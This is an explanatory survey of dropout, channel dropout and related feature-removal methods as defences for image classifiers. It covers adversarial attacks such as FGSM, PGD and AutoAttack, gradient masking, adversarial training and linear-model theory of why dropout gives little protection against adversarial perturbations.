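# Channel selection and feature dropout as regularisers for robustness in deep networks

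## What are channels, and how is robustness measured?

Channel selection and feature dropout are families of methods that switch off, weaken or remove parts of a neural network's internal representation. Dropout began as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Researchers have since tried dropout and many related methods to make image classifiers robust, so that their answers stay correct despite noise, blur, a change in the kind of picture, or an alteration that an attacker has computed to cause an error. The idea is that some internal features are unreliable, and a network that relies less on them gives an attacker less to exploit. This has proved hard to test, largely because almost any defence can look good against a weak attack.

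### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network passes an image through a chain of layers. A common test case is ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat and ship. Each image enters as three 32 × 32 grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer has 64 filters, each a block of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 learned weights. The layer slides each filter over the image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. Each filter's sums form a new grid called a channel. Its values, called activations, are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low elsewhere. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) then sets negative activations to zero.

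Later layers repeat the procedure with channels in place of colours. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) lists the layers of the CIFAR-10 version of the network, in which the number of channels rises from 64 to 512 while the grids shrink from 32 × 32 to 4 × 4. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that earlier architectures also reduce resolution as they add channels. The layers are grouped into residual blocks, each of which computes a correction F(x) to its input x and passes on F(x) + x. A filter near the end spans all 512 incoming channels, so it has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights, enough to respond to complex combinations of simpler patterns.

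The last residual block produces the penultimate layer, where most of the methods in this field intervene. Here the network averages each channel over its 16 positions, a step called global average pooling that goes back to *Network In Network* (2013). The 512 averages $a_1, \dots, a_{512}$ then enter a linear layer, which computes a score, or logit, for each class $k$:

$$s_k = b_k + \sum_{i=1}^{512} w_{k,i}\, a_i$$

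The network predicts the class with the highest score. Suppose a channel has an average activation of 2, with a weight of 0.3 for "cat" and −0.2 for "dog". It adds 0.6 to the cat score and subtracts 0.4 from the dog score, and setting the channel to zero removes both contributions. The gradient of $s_k$ with respect to $a_i$ is $w_{k,i}$, so at this layer the weights are the channels' relevances, as Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *CIFS*. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a channel with a negative weight for a class can never raise that class's score. In earlier layers, a channel's relevance depends on the image and predicts only the effect of small changes in its activation.

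### Adversarial examples and the budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) traces this weakness to weighted sums, the same kind of sum that produces a class score. If a unit computes $w^\top x$ and the attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ to the input, the result shifts by $w^\top \eta$. If each input value can change by at most ε, the most damaging perturbation is $\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which shifts the result by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. Many changes too small to notice can therefore add up to a large shift. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the shift is about $96m$ at ε = 8/255, or about 3 per cent of the brightness range.

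The perturbation budget ε needs a measure of distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses three: the number of altered pixels ($L_0$), the Euclidean distance ($L_2$) and the largest change to any single value ($L_\infty$). Most experiments on channels use $L_\infty$. None of these measures matches human perception exactly.

A threat model specifies the attacker's budget and knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of the defence, but not the outcome of random draws made at test time. A black-box attacker can only query the network, or must craft examples on a substitute network and rely on them transferring. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Measured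 robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest attack within that budget, because a better attack may lower it. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is difficult for large networks.

### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss (the quantity that training minimises) with respect to the pixels, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget:

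$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ for the true label and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ for the projection back into the allowed perturbation range. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD remains the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

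PGD can fail because it usually maximises cross-entropy, which depends on the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes. When the network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy almost vanishes, leaving the attack with nothing to follow. The C&W attack of Carlini and Wagner avoids this by using the logits. It looks for a small perturbation that closes the gap between the logit of a wrong class and the highest logit among the other classes. Carlini and Wagner used it to find adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks protected by defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. Evaluations with a fixed perturbation budget usually keep only the C&W loss and optimise it with PGD steps.

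*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far. One uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same if a defence multiplies all the logits by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. AutoAttack has become the common measure of robustness. By 2022, the RobustBench leaderboard had used it to score more than 120 defence models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically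 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

Yan and colleagues ran most of these attacks on a single ResNet-18 that they had trained on adversarial examples, with ε = 8/255. They used a reduced version of AutoAttack, with two of its component attacks and 2,000 test images.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 84.56 |
| FGSM | 55.11 |
| PGD-20 | 46.62 |
| C&W loss, 30 steps | 45.95 |
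| PGD-100 | 44.72 |
| AutoAttack, reduced | 44.00 |

A single FGSM step lowers accuracy by 29 points. PGD-20 lowers it by another 8.5, more than all the later attacks combined, so a defence tested only with FGSM will look more robust than it is. The attacks in the middle of the range do not always rank in the same order. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 45.8 per cent under PGD-20 and 46.8 per cent after 30 steps on the C&W loss.

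### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Every attack above except Square Attack needs useful gradients. Gradient masking occurs when a defence deprives the attacker of these gradients without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) listed five symptoms of gradient masking and distinguished three causes: operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that the gradient explodes or vanishes.

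- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. With no limit, an attacker could replace the picture altogether, so success should reach 100 per cent.
- Random sampling inside the budget turns up adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
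- A larger budget does not bring more successes.

Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. In one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein examined, the logits were so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounded to zero for almost every pixel. The cross-entropy part of AutoAttack reduced the model's accuracy only from 81.30 to 79.67 per cent, while the full ensemble reduced it to 40.22. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predictions, made ordinary PGD far more effective. This matters for methods that multiply channels by a mask, because they can inadvertently change the scale of the logits.

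The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. If an operation has no useful derivative, the attacker can leave the forward pass unchanged and substitute a smooth approximation of the operation when computing the gradient. If the network is random, the attacker can average gradients over many draws. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of those completely and one in part. One of the nine, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones. Combined with training on adversarial examples, it had kept 80 per cent accuracy against its designers' own attack. An adaptive attack reduced this to 30 per cent, which is lower than the same training achieves without the encoding.

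AutoAttack detects many such failures but does not adapt to them. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published models that use no randomness at test time and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. They recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but a channel method that passes it may still fail against an attack that targets its mask.

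### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, and nearly every channel method worth discussing builds on it or competes with it. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ within the budget that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images. In practice, the inner part is a short run of PGD on each batch of images, with seven steps in their CIFAR-10 experiments. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. Their widened ResNet reached 95.2 per cent with ordinary training and 87.3 per cent with adversarial training. Adversarial training also needs more capacity, because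 a boundary that stays some distance from every training image is more complicated than one that only separates the classes. Some of their small networks, trained against PGD, learned only to predict the same class for every image. Any method that removes channels has to account for this need, because it reduces the network's capacity.

Two variants are often used as baselines. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, which trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the network's output changes under attack. The method is derived by splitting robust error into ordinary errors and correct answers too near the decision boundary. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Zou, Wang and colleagues) introduced MART, which handles training images differently if the network misclassifies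 them even without an attack.

Running adversarial training for too long can reduce robustness, which distorts many comparisons between methods. Ordinary training seldom has this problem. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates), then declines while the training loss keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. Robust accuracy fell from a peak of 56.8 per cent to 48.6 per cent by the end of training on CIFAR-10, and from 37.3 to 14.5 per cent on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at a budget of 4/255. Plain adversarial training, stopped at the right time, matched the published result of TRADES, so most of TRADES's apparent advantage had come from the choice of when to stop. Rice and colleagues also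 tried penalties on the size of the weights and two forms of data augmentation that blank out or blend images. None of these regularisers beat early stopping when training ran to the end.

Papers therefore report robust accuracy at the best epoch, the last epoch or both, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The gap between the two can be as large as the effect under study. The ResNet-18 in the table above had 50.64 per cent robust accuracy against PGD-20 at its best epoch and 46.62 per cent at its last. A channel method that only prevented this decline would look four points better in a last-epoch comparison and no better in a best-epoch one. Picking the best epoch by test accuracy is also slightly unfair, because it uses the test set to choose the model. Rice and colleagues found that using 1,000 held-out training images instead worked almost as well.

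### Corruptions without an attacker

Networks also make errors on images degraded by noise, fog or poor compression, with no attacker involved. The usual benchmarks for these errors are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2019. Both benchmarks apply 15 kinds of corruption, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, to the standard test images at five levels of severity. Researchers train a network without these corruptions and average its score over all of them. Tests of domain change go further by using a different kind of image, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs.

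Success on such corruption benchmarks is weak evidence of robustness to attacks, which needs to be tested separately. Random noise with an average of zero mostly cancels out in a weighted sum, whereas an adversarial perturbation lines up with the weights. As a control, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with two kinds of random noise. These networks misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 per cent of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4 per cent for a network without noise training and 17.9 per cent for one with adversarial training.

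### Four ways to intervene on features

The methods differ in when they act and in what decides which features go.

| Intervention | When it acts | What chooses the features |
|---|---|---|
| Random dropping | During training, normally not afterwards | Chance |
| Sparsifying at test time | On each image the finished network classifies | The size of the activations, sometimes combined with chance |
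| Learned selection | On each image, in training and in use | A trained component, such as an auxiliary classifier that estimates relevance |
| Permanent pruning | Before use, and then for all images alike | A score for each weight or channel |

These differences determine how far to trust a reported robust accuracy. Random dropping and pruning both leave an ordinary network with fixed weights, so standard attacks apply without modification. Sparsifying at test time introduces randomness or abrupt cut-offs into the gradient computation, and both are known causes of gradient masking. With learned selection, an attacker can also target the selecting component, using an image that makes it suppress channels needed for a correct prediction.

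## Should dropping features at random make a network more robust?

Dropping a random share of the features at every training step prevents the network from depending on any single one. This redundancy should limit the damage when an attacker deletes a few features, but it can fail to help when the attacker changes every input value slightly, as the usual budget of 8/255 allows. The difference appears even in a linear model.

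### The penalty hidden in dropout

During training, dropout keeps each unit with probability q and sets the others to zero, with a new random draw for every example. Most software also multiplies the surviving activations by 1/q so that each unit's average activation stays the same. At test time the network uses all its units. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) gives 0.5 to 0.8 as the typical range of q for hidden units.

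Take a linear model with the score $s = \sum_i w_i x_i$ and a target value y. Dropout multiplies each feature by a random $m_i$, which equals 1/q with probability q and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 1 and its variance is (1−q)/q. The expected squared error of a noisy score is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Because the draws are independent, the variances of the separate terms add up:

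$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - \textstyle\sum_i m_i w_i x_i\big)^2\Big] = (y - s)^2 + \frac{1-q}{q}\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

Averaged over the random draws, the dropout loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty. The penalty is the sum of the squared contributions $w_i x_i$, multiplied by a factor that is 0.25 at q = 0.8 and 1 at q = 0.5. Srivastava and colleagues derive this result and identify it as a form of ridge regression, the classical method of penalising squared weights, except that each weight's penalty grows with the size of its feature. Wager, Wang and Liang, in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, describe dropout as rescaling all features to a common size and then applying the ordinary ridge penalty. That rescaling causes the trouble described below.

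The formula describes an average, and actual training only approximates it. In *Dropout Regularization Versus ℓ2-Penalization in the Linear Model*, Clara, Langer and Schmidt-Hieber (2024) proved that gradient descent with dropout and a fixed learning rate never converges to the penalised solution, because some randomness remains however long it runs. The running average of the weights does converge to it. They also studied a simplified variant that randomly masks the weight updates and leaves the features intact. This variant converges to the ordinary least-squares solution, which has no penalty. In the linear model, at least, the regularisation therefore comes from corrupting the features rather than from skipping updates at random.

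For a classifier with a logistic loss there is no exact formula, but Wager and colleagues derive a good approximation. Each example's penalty becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}\;p(1-p)\sum_i w_i^2 x_i^2$$

where p is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. The factor p(1−p) is largest at p = 0.5 and close to zero for a confident prediction. A feature can therefore have a large weight at little cost if it is usually zero and makes the model confident whenever it appears. Wager and colleagues tested this with 50 useful features, each active 4 per cent of the time, among 1,000 useless ones. On test examples with an active useful feature, dropout reached 73 per cent accuracy and an ordinary squared penalty reached 66 per cent. Rare, telling features are common in text, where dropout had already done well. They are less welcome if an attacker can switch them on.

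### How much an attacker can take away

Suppose the correct class has a positive score. To lower it as far as the budget ε allows, the attacker applies the worst-case perturbation from the previous section with its sign reversed, and the score falls by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

which is the earlier shift εmn written as a norm of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated its force on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten threes from sevens. The error rate was 1.6 per cent on clean digits and 99 per cent at ε = 0.25, on pixel values that run from 0 to 1.

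In this model adversarial training needs no search for the worst perturbation, because the formula already supplies it. The loss for an example with label y = ±1 and bias b becomes

$$\log\left(1 + \exp\left(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y(w^\top x + b)\right)\right)$$

The norm $\lVert w\rVert_1$ sits inside the adversarial loss, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, whereas an ordinary penalty added outside the loss still applies in full. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this difference was large in practice. In a network for handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, but an external penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5 per cent error on the training data.

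An attacker with a Euclidean budget, $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le \varepsilon$, does best by moving the input directly against the weight vector, which lowers the score by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$. (The same two norms appear in the robustness certificates that Steunou (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, derives for linear classifiers on sparse projections.)

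Both expressions contain only the weights, whereas the dropout penalty contains the products $w_i x_i$. They differ most when a feature is absent from an image. With $x_i = 0$, the feature's weight does not affect the dropout penalty on that image, but the attacker can still push the feature to ε or −ε and move the score by $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The rare features that get large weights under dropout are absent from most images.

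Dropout fits much better with an attacker who can only delete. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, studied this case years before dropout, with spam filters and failing camera pixels in mind. A word such as "hurricane" may identify spam in the training data and then vanish from next month's messages. In their model an opponent sets K features of each example to zero. The most harmful choice is the K features with the largest contributions $y\,w_j x_j$, so the worst-case loss is

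$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top x + \text{the sum of the } K \text{ largest } y\,w_j x_j\Big)$$

Without the last term, this is the hinge loss of a standard support vector machine, which is zero once an example is on the correct side by a margin of 1. Although the opponent chooses among a huge number of subsets, Globerson and Roweis showed that training against the worst of them reduces to a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. They considered random deletion, which dropout simulates, but rejected it because real deletions may not follow the assumed probabilities.

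In a synthetic test, one of 20 features had a true weight of 5 and the others had a weight of −2. The important feature was then deleted from a growing share of the test examples. The standard support vector machine's error rose with the share of deletions, while the error of the classifier trained against the worst single deletion stayed roughly constant.

### Four strong features against 96 weak ones

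An illustrative calculation compares the penalty and the attacks. Suppose that a model can reach a score of 10 with either four strong features, each with the value 1, or 96 weak features, each with the value 0.1. The weights are equal within each group. The table gives the general formula for n features of value v that together produce a score S, and then the two cases.

| | Formula | 4 strong features | 96 weak features |
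|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on each feature | S/(nv) | 2.5 | 1.04 |
| Dropout penalty, q = 0.5 | S²/n | 25 | 1.04 |
| Score lost to an $L_\infty$ attack, ε = 0.05 | εS/v | 0.5 | 5 |
| Score lost to an $L_2$ attack, ε = 0.5 | εS/(v√n) | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Score lost when K = 4 features disappear | KS/n | 10 | 0.42 |

The dropout penalty is 24 times lower for the weak group, yet an $L_\infty$ attack does ten times as much damage to it. This is because the penalty depends on how many features contribute to the output, while the damage depends only on how large each feature is. The penalty does not account for the fact that a change of 0.05 is half of a weak feature but a twentieth of a strong one.

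If the model can use both groups at once, the dropout penalty is lowest when each of the 100 features contributes 0.1. The weak features then supply 96 per cent of the score, and the attacker removes 4.8 of the 10 points. With an ordinary penalty on squared weights, which lacks dropout's rescaling, the strong features would supply 81 per cent of the score and the attacker would remove only 1.4 points. In this example, dropout is worse than the ordinary penalty it resembles.

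Several changes to the example would alter the verdict, including a change to the attacker's budget. If the attacker deletes features, removing four erases the strong group's entire score, while lowering the weak group's score by 2.5 points requires removing 24. An $L_2$ attack falls between deletion and the original attack. It hurts the weak group about twice as much as the strong one here, but the loss shrinks as the weak group grows. With more than 400 weak features, the weak group would be the safer choice, and dropout and $L_2$ robustness would both favour it.

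The result also depends on how easily the attacker can move each feature. The calculation assumes that strong and weak features shift by the same absolute amount. This is true by definition for pixels under an $L_\infty$ budget, but it need not be true for channels deep inside a network, which the attacker can change only through the pixels. If each feature moved in proportion to its value, both groups would lose the same share of the score. If all features had the same value and contributed positively, the $L_\infty$ loss would be the same however the model divided the score among them, and dropout would do no harm.

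Dropout clearly helps when weights cancel each other out. Suppose two identical features both have the value 1. Weights of 10 and −9 give a score of 1, as do weights of ½ and ½. With the first pair, the dropout penalty is 181 at q = 0.5, and an $L_\infty$ attacker can lower the score by 19ε. With the second pair, the penalty is 0.5 and the attacker can lower the score by only ε. Overfitted models often contain such delicate cancellations, and dropout could plausibly improve robustness by removing them. The effect on a real network depends on which of these situations is more common, which can't be determined from the linear theory.

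### Weak features that together predict almost perfectly

The example matters mainly if real data contain many weak but useful features. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) modelled data of this kind in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a tiny average shift of ηy towards the correct label. A single weak feature is almost useless, but averaging all d of them cancels out the noise. A classifier that does this is more than 99 per cent accurate once η is at least 3/√d, which is 0.03 for 10,000 weak features.

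An attacker with a budget of 2η can then move every weak feature from an average of ηy to −ηy, so that the whole group looks as though it came from the other class. With 10,000 features that takes a change of only 0.06, and the accuracy of the averaging classifier falls below 1 per cent. The strong feature, at ±1, hardly notices a change of this size, so a classifier that uses it alone keeps 95 per cent accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can have both advantages on these data. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

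$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For p = 0.95, a classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy can have at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent clean accuracy can have at most 76 per cent. The theorem applies to every training method, including dropout.

Here too, the dropout penalty favours the weak features, which are the wrong ones for robustness. With q = 0.5, producing an average score of 1 for the positive class incurs a penalty of about 1.2 using the strong feature and about 0.11 using the 10,000 weak features together. Adversarial training instead puts the weight on the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine, where ordinary training gives over 99 per cent clean accuracy and under 1 per cent robust accuracy, while training on the adversarial loss gives clean and robust accuracy of p.

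The model is deliberately extreme. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) criticises it for suggesting that non-robust features alone can give the best possible accuracy, and offers a variation in which neither kind of feature is perfect and the most accurate classifier combines them. In this variation, a classifier that relies on the weak features alone still drops to 0 per cent accuracy under attack. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) keeps the basic contrast, using synthetic data in which robust features have a high amplitude and non-robust features have a low amplitude but are more numerous.

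Tsipras and colleagues also looked for the pattern in real handwritten digits, using linear classifiers. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave them none. They then trained a standard classifier, without any adversarial examples, on the well-correlated pixels alone. This classifier was robust, but adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. This is evidence for removing features only if the method selects the weak ones, and dropout removes strong and weak features equally often.

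### Why dropped positions leak

So far each feature has been a single number, but a channel is a grid of numbers. Neighbouring positions in the grid usually have similar values because neighbouring parts of an image look alike. If dropout zeroes one position, the next layer can get nearly the same information from the position beside it.

Tompson, Goroshin and colleagues (2014) encountered this problem in *Efficient Object Localization Using Convolutional Networks*, using a network that locates human joints in photographs. Ordinary dropout lengthened training but did not prevent overfitting. They attributed this to the fact that each weight in a filter receives gradients from many positions. When dropout removes one position, its neighbour still contributes an almost identical gradient. The total gradient shrinks, which has an effect like lowering the learning rate, but the network does not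 have to learn to do without the channel.

Ordinary dropout has a negligible chance of removing a whole channel before global average pooling. Spilsbury and Camps (2019), in *Don't ignore Dropout in Fully Convolutional Networks*, point out that every position in the channel would have to drop out at once. For the 4 × 4 channels at the end of the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, with q = 0.5, that happens on average once in 65,536 draws. After pooling, each channel is a single number, so ordinary dropout removes whole channels.

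SpatialDropout, Tompson and colleagues' solution, makes one random draw per channel and applies it to every position, so each channel is either kept whole or set to zero. In most later papers, "channel dropout" refers to this method.

DropBlock, from Ghiasi, Lin and Le (2018), in *DropBlock*, removes square patches instead. For each channel it picks random centres, zeroes a block of b × b positions around each and scales up the rest to compensate. If the channel is f positions wide and the aim is to keep a share q of them, each permitted centre is chosen with probability

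$$\gamma = \frac{1-q}{b^2}\cdot\frac{f^2}{(f-b+1)^2}$$

The second factor adjusts γ because each block must fit inside the grid. In a 14 × 14 channel with b = 7 and q = 0.9, γ is about 0.006 for each of 64 possible centres, so an average of 0.4 blocks are dropped per channel, or about 20 of the 196 positions. The method is ordinary dropout when b = 1 and SpatialDropout when a block is as large as the grid. Ghiasi and colleagues got better results by starting with q = 1 and lowering it gradually, because heavy dropping early in training hindered learning.

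On clean ImageNet photographs, a 50-layer ResNet reached 76.51 per cent accuracy without any of these methods, 76.80 with dropout, 77.41 with SpatialDropout and 78.13 with DropBlock. But SpatialDropout did better than DropBlock when Spilsbury and Camps trained a network to outline objects using a tenth of the usual training images. Introducing SpatialDropout gradually throughout the network raised the overlap between predicted and true outlines from 0.49 to 0.59, while the best version with DropBlock reached 0.55. A square block may also cover only part of a feature. In *DropCluster*, Chen, Gautier and Aydore (2020) grouped the correlated positions in trained networks and found that the groups had irregular shapes that differed between channels, so they dropped these groups instead of square blocks.

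Ghiasi and colleagues also tested robustness more directly, by dropping features from trained networks at test time. Networks trained by dropping 7 × 7 blocks coped well with losing either single positions or blocks. Networks trained by dropping single positions coped with losing single positions, but their accuracy fell faster when whole blocks were dropped. Training had protected each network against the kind of damage used in training and against milder forms of it. An adversarial perturbation is not a milder form of either kind of damage, because it leaves every feature in place and shifts many of them together.

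### The penalty on a whole channel

The same calculation as before shows how much stronger channel dropout is. Let the n positions of a channel contribute $c_1, \dots, c_n$ to a score. Ordinary dropout gives each position its own random multiplier, so the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squares. Channel dropout uses one multiplier for all of them, so the penalty is proportional to the square of the sum:

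$$\text{unit dropout: } \frac{1-q}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i^2 \qquad\qquad \text{channel dropout: } \frac{1-q}{q}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\Big)^2$$

If every position contributes the same amount a, the unit penalty is na² and the channel penalty is (na)². The channel penalty is therefore n times as large, or 16 times for a 4 × 4 grid and 1,024 times for a 32 × 32 grid. If half the positions contribute a and half contribute −a, the unit penalty is still na², but the channel penalty is zero because removing the whole channel would leave the score unchanged.

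*On the Regularization Properties of Structured Dropout* (Pal, Lane and colleagues, 2019) proves the general version for linear networks with one hidden layer, where dropping a block of units adds a penalty on the squared norm of the block's combined contribution. It also shows that when the share of dropped units rises suitably with the width of the layer, every block contributes equally in the best solution. Channel dropout thus makes the penalty effective in convolutional layers without changing which solutions it favours. A network can still lower the penalty by spreading a score over many weak channels, so the conflict in the example above applies to channels as well as single features.

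Pal and colleagues showed that, when the share of dropped units is fixed, a wide enough layer can make the dropout penalty as small as one likes. Replacing a hidden unit with two identical copies, each with half the original outgoing weights, halves the penalty for that unit, and repeating the step drives it towards zero. The network's output stays the same for every input, so every adversarial example still works. A low dropout penalty therefore does not guarantee robustness, because it depends on how the network divides its computation among units, which can change without affecting any adversarial example.

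### What dropout is provably robust to

There is nevertheless a precise sense in which dropout training is optimal against an opponent. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal*, describe a game between a statistician, who chooses the weights of a model, and "nature", an imaginary opponent who corrupts the data. The models are generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. Nature multiplies each feature by a random number and tries to make the expected loss as large as possible, subject to these rules:

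- Each multiplier lies between 0 and 1/q.
- Its average is 1.
- The multipliers are independent of one another and of the example they corrupt.

Blanchet and colleagues proved that dropout noise is the most harmful noise the rules allow. The loss is a convex function of the score, so its average rises as the noise spreads out. The most spread-out noise allowed takes only the two extreme values, 0 and 1/q, and it must take the value 1/q with probability q for its average to be 1. Minimising the dropout loss is therefore the statistician's best defence. The dropout training loss is also an upper limit on the model's expected loss under any distribution that the allowed noise could produce from the training data. A similar result holds for dropout applied to the hidden units of a network with one hidden layer.

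This guarantee covers faulty measurements whose errors are proportional to the measured value and independent of each other. It does not cover adversarial examples, mainly because it requires independence. In the earlier example, the $L_\infty$ attacker cut each weak feature from 0.1 to 0.05, a multiplier of 0.5. With q = 0.5, the rules allow any multiplier between 0 and 2, so each change is allowed on its own. But they exclude an attacker who looks at the weights and halves all 96 features together. Dropout would do as much damage only if it kept 24 or fewer of the 96 features, which happens about once in two million draws. The attacker does this much damage every time, but a penalty based on average damage gives almost no weight to such a rare event.

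The theorem is also limited as a statement about new data because, as Blanchet and colleagues note, multiplying the features of a finite training set will not generally reproduce the distribution the data came from. They therefore choose the dropout rate by a different criterion, the chance that the training loss exceeds the true expected loss. They recommend a rate proportional to 1/√n for n training examples, so with a hundred times as much data, a tenth as many features are dropped. This is sensible for a method that guards against overfitting, since more data also reduces overfitting, but an attacker's budget does not depend on how much data the defender collects. Consistent with this, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) found that dropout at a rate of 0.5 had no significant effect on the success of attacks against network intrusion detectors.

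## Are networks trained with dropout more robust in practice?

Experiments largely agree with the linear theory. Dropout in ordinary training gives little or no protection against adversarial examples, although it can keep a fast form of adversarial training from failing. Methods that choose which features to drop have improved results on corrupted images and new domains, but other researchers could not clearly reproduce some of these gains.

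### Attacks on networks trained with dropout

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that generic strategies such as dropout "do not confer a significant reduction" in vulnerability to adversarial examples. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not compare a network trained with dropout to the same network trained without it. The digit network mentioned earlier was trained with dropout, and it misclassified 89.4 per cent of FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in the wrong answers.

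They also tested an ensemble of 12 such networks, each with its own starting weights and random dropout draws. The ensemble misclassified 91.1 per cent of the adversarial examples computed against the whole ensemble, and 87.9 per cent of those computed against a single member. This suggests that averaging did not cancel out the quirks of individual networks, which is relevant because a common explanation of dropout is that it approximates the average of many smaller networks.

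In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) compared networks trained with and without dropout, as a control for a defence that drops activations at test time. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 without dropout and several more at different dropout rates, then attacked them all with FGSM. The ordinary network's accuracy fell from 89.8 per cent on clean images to 66.3 per cent at a budget of only 1/255 and 56.4 per cent at 2/255. The dropout networks did about as well but no better, whether dropout was off at test time, as is usual, or on. Dhillon and colleagues suspect that training with dropout makes all the random masks produce similar outputs, so an attack that works on one mask works on the rest. Since dropout did not help against FGSM, it is unlikely to help against PGD, which is a stronger attack.

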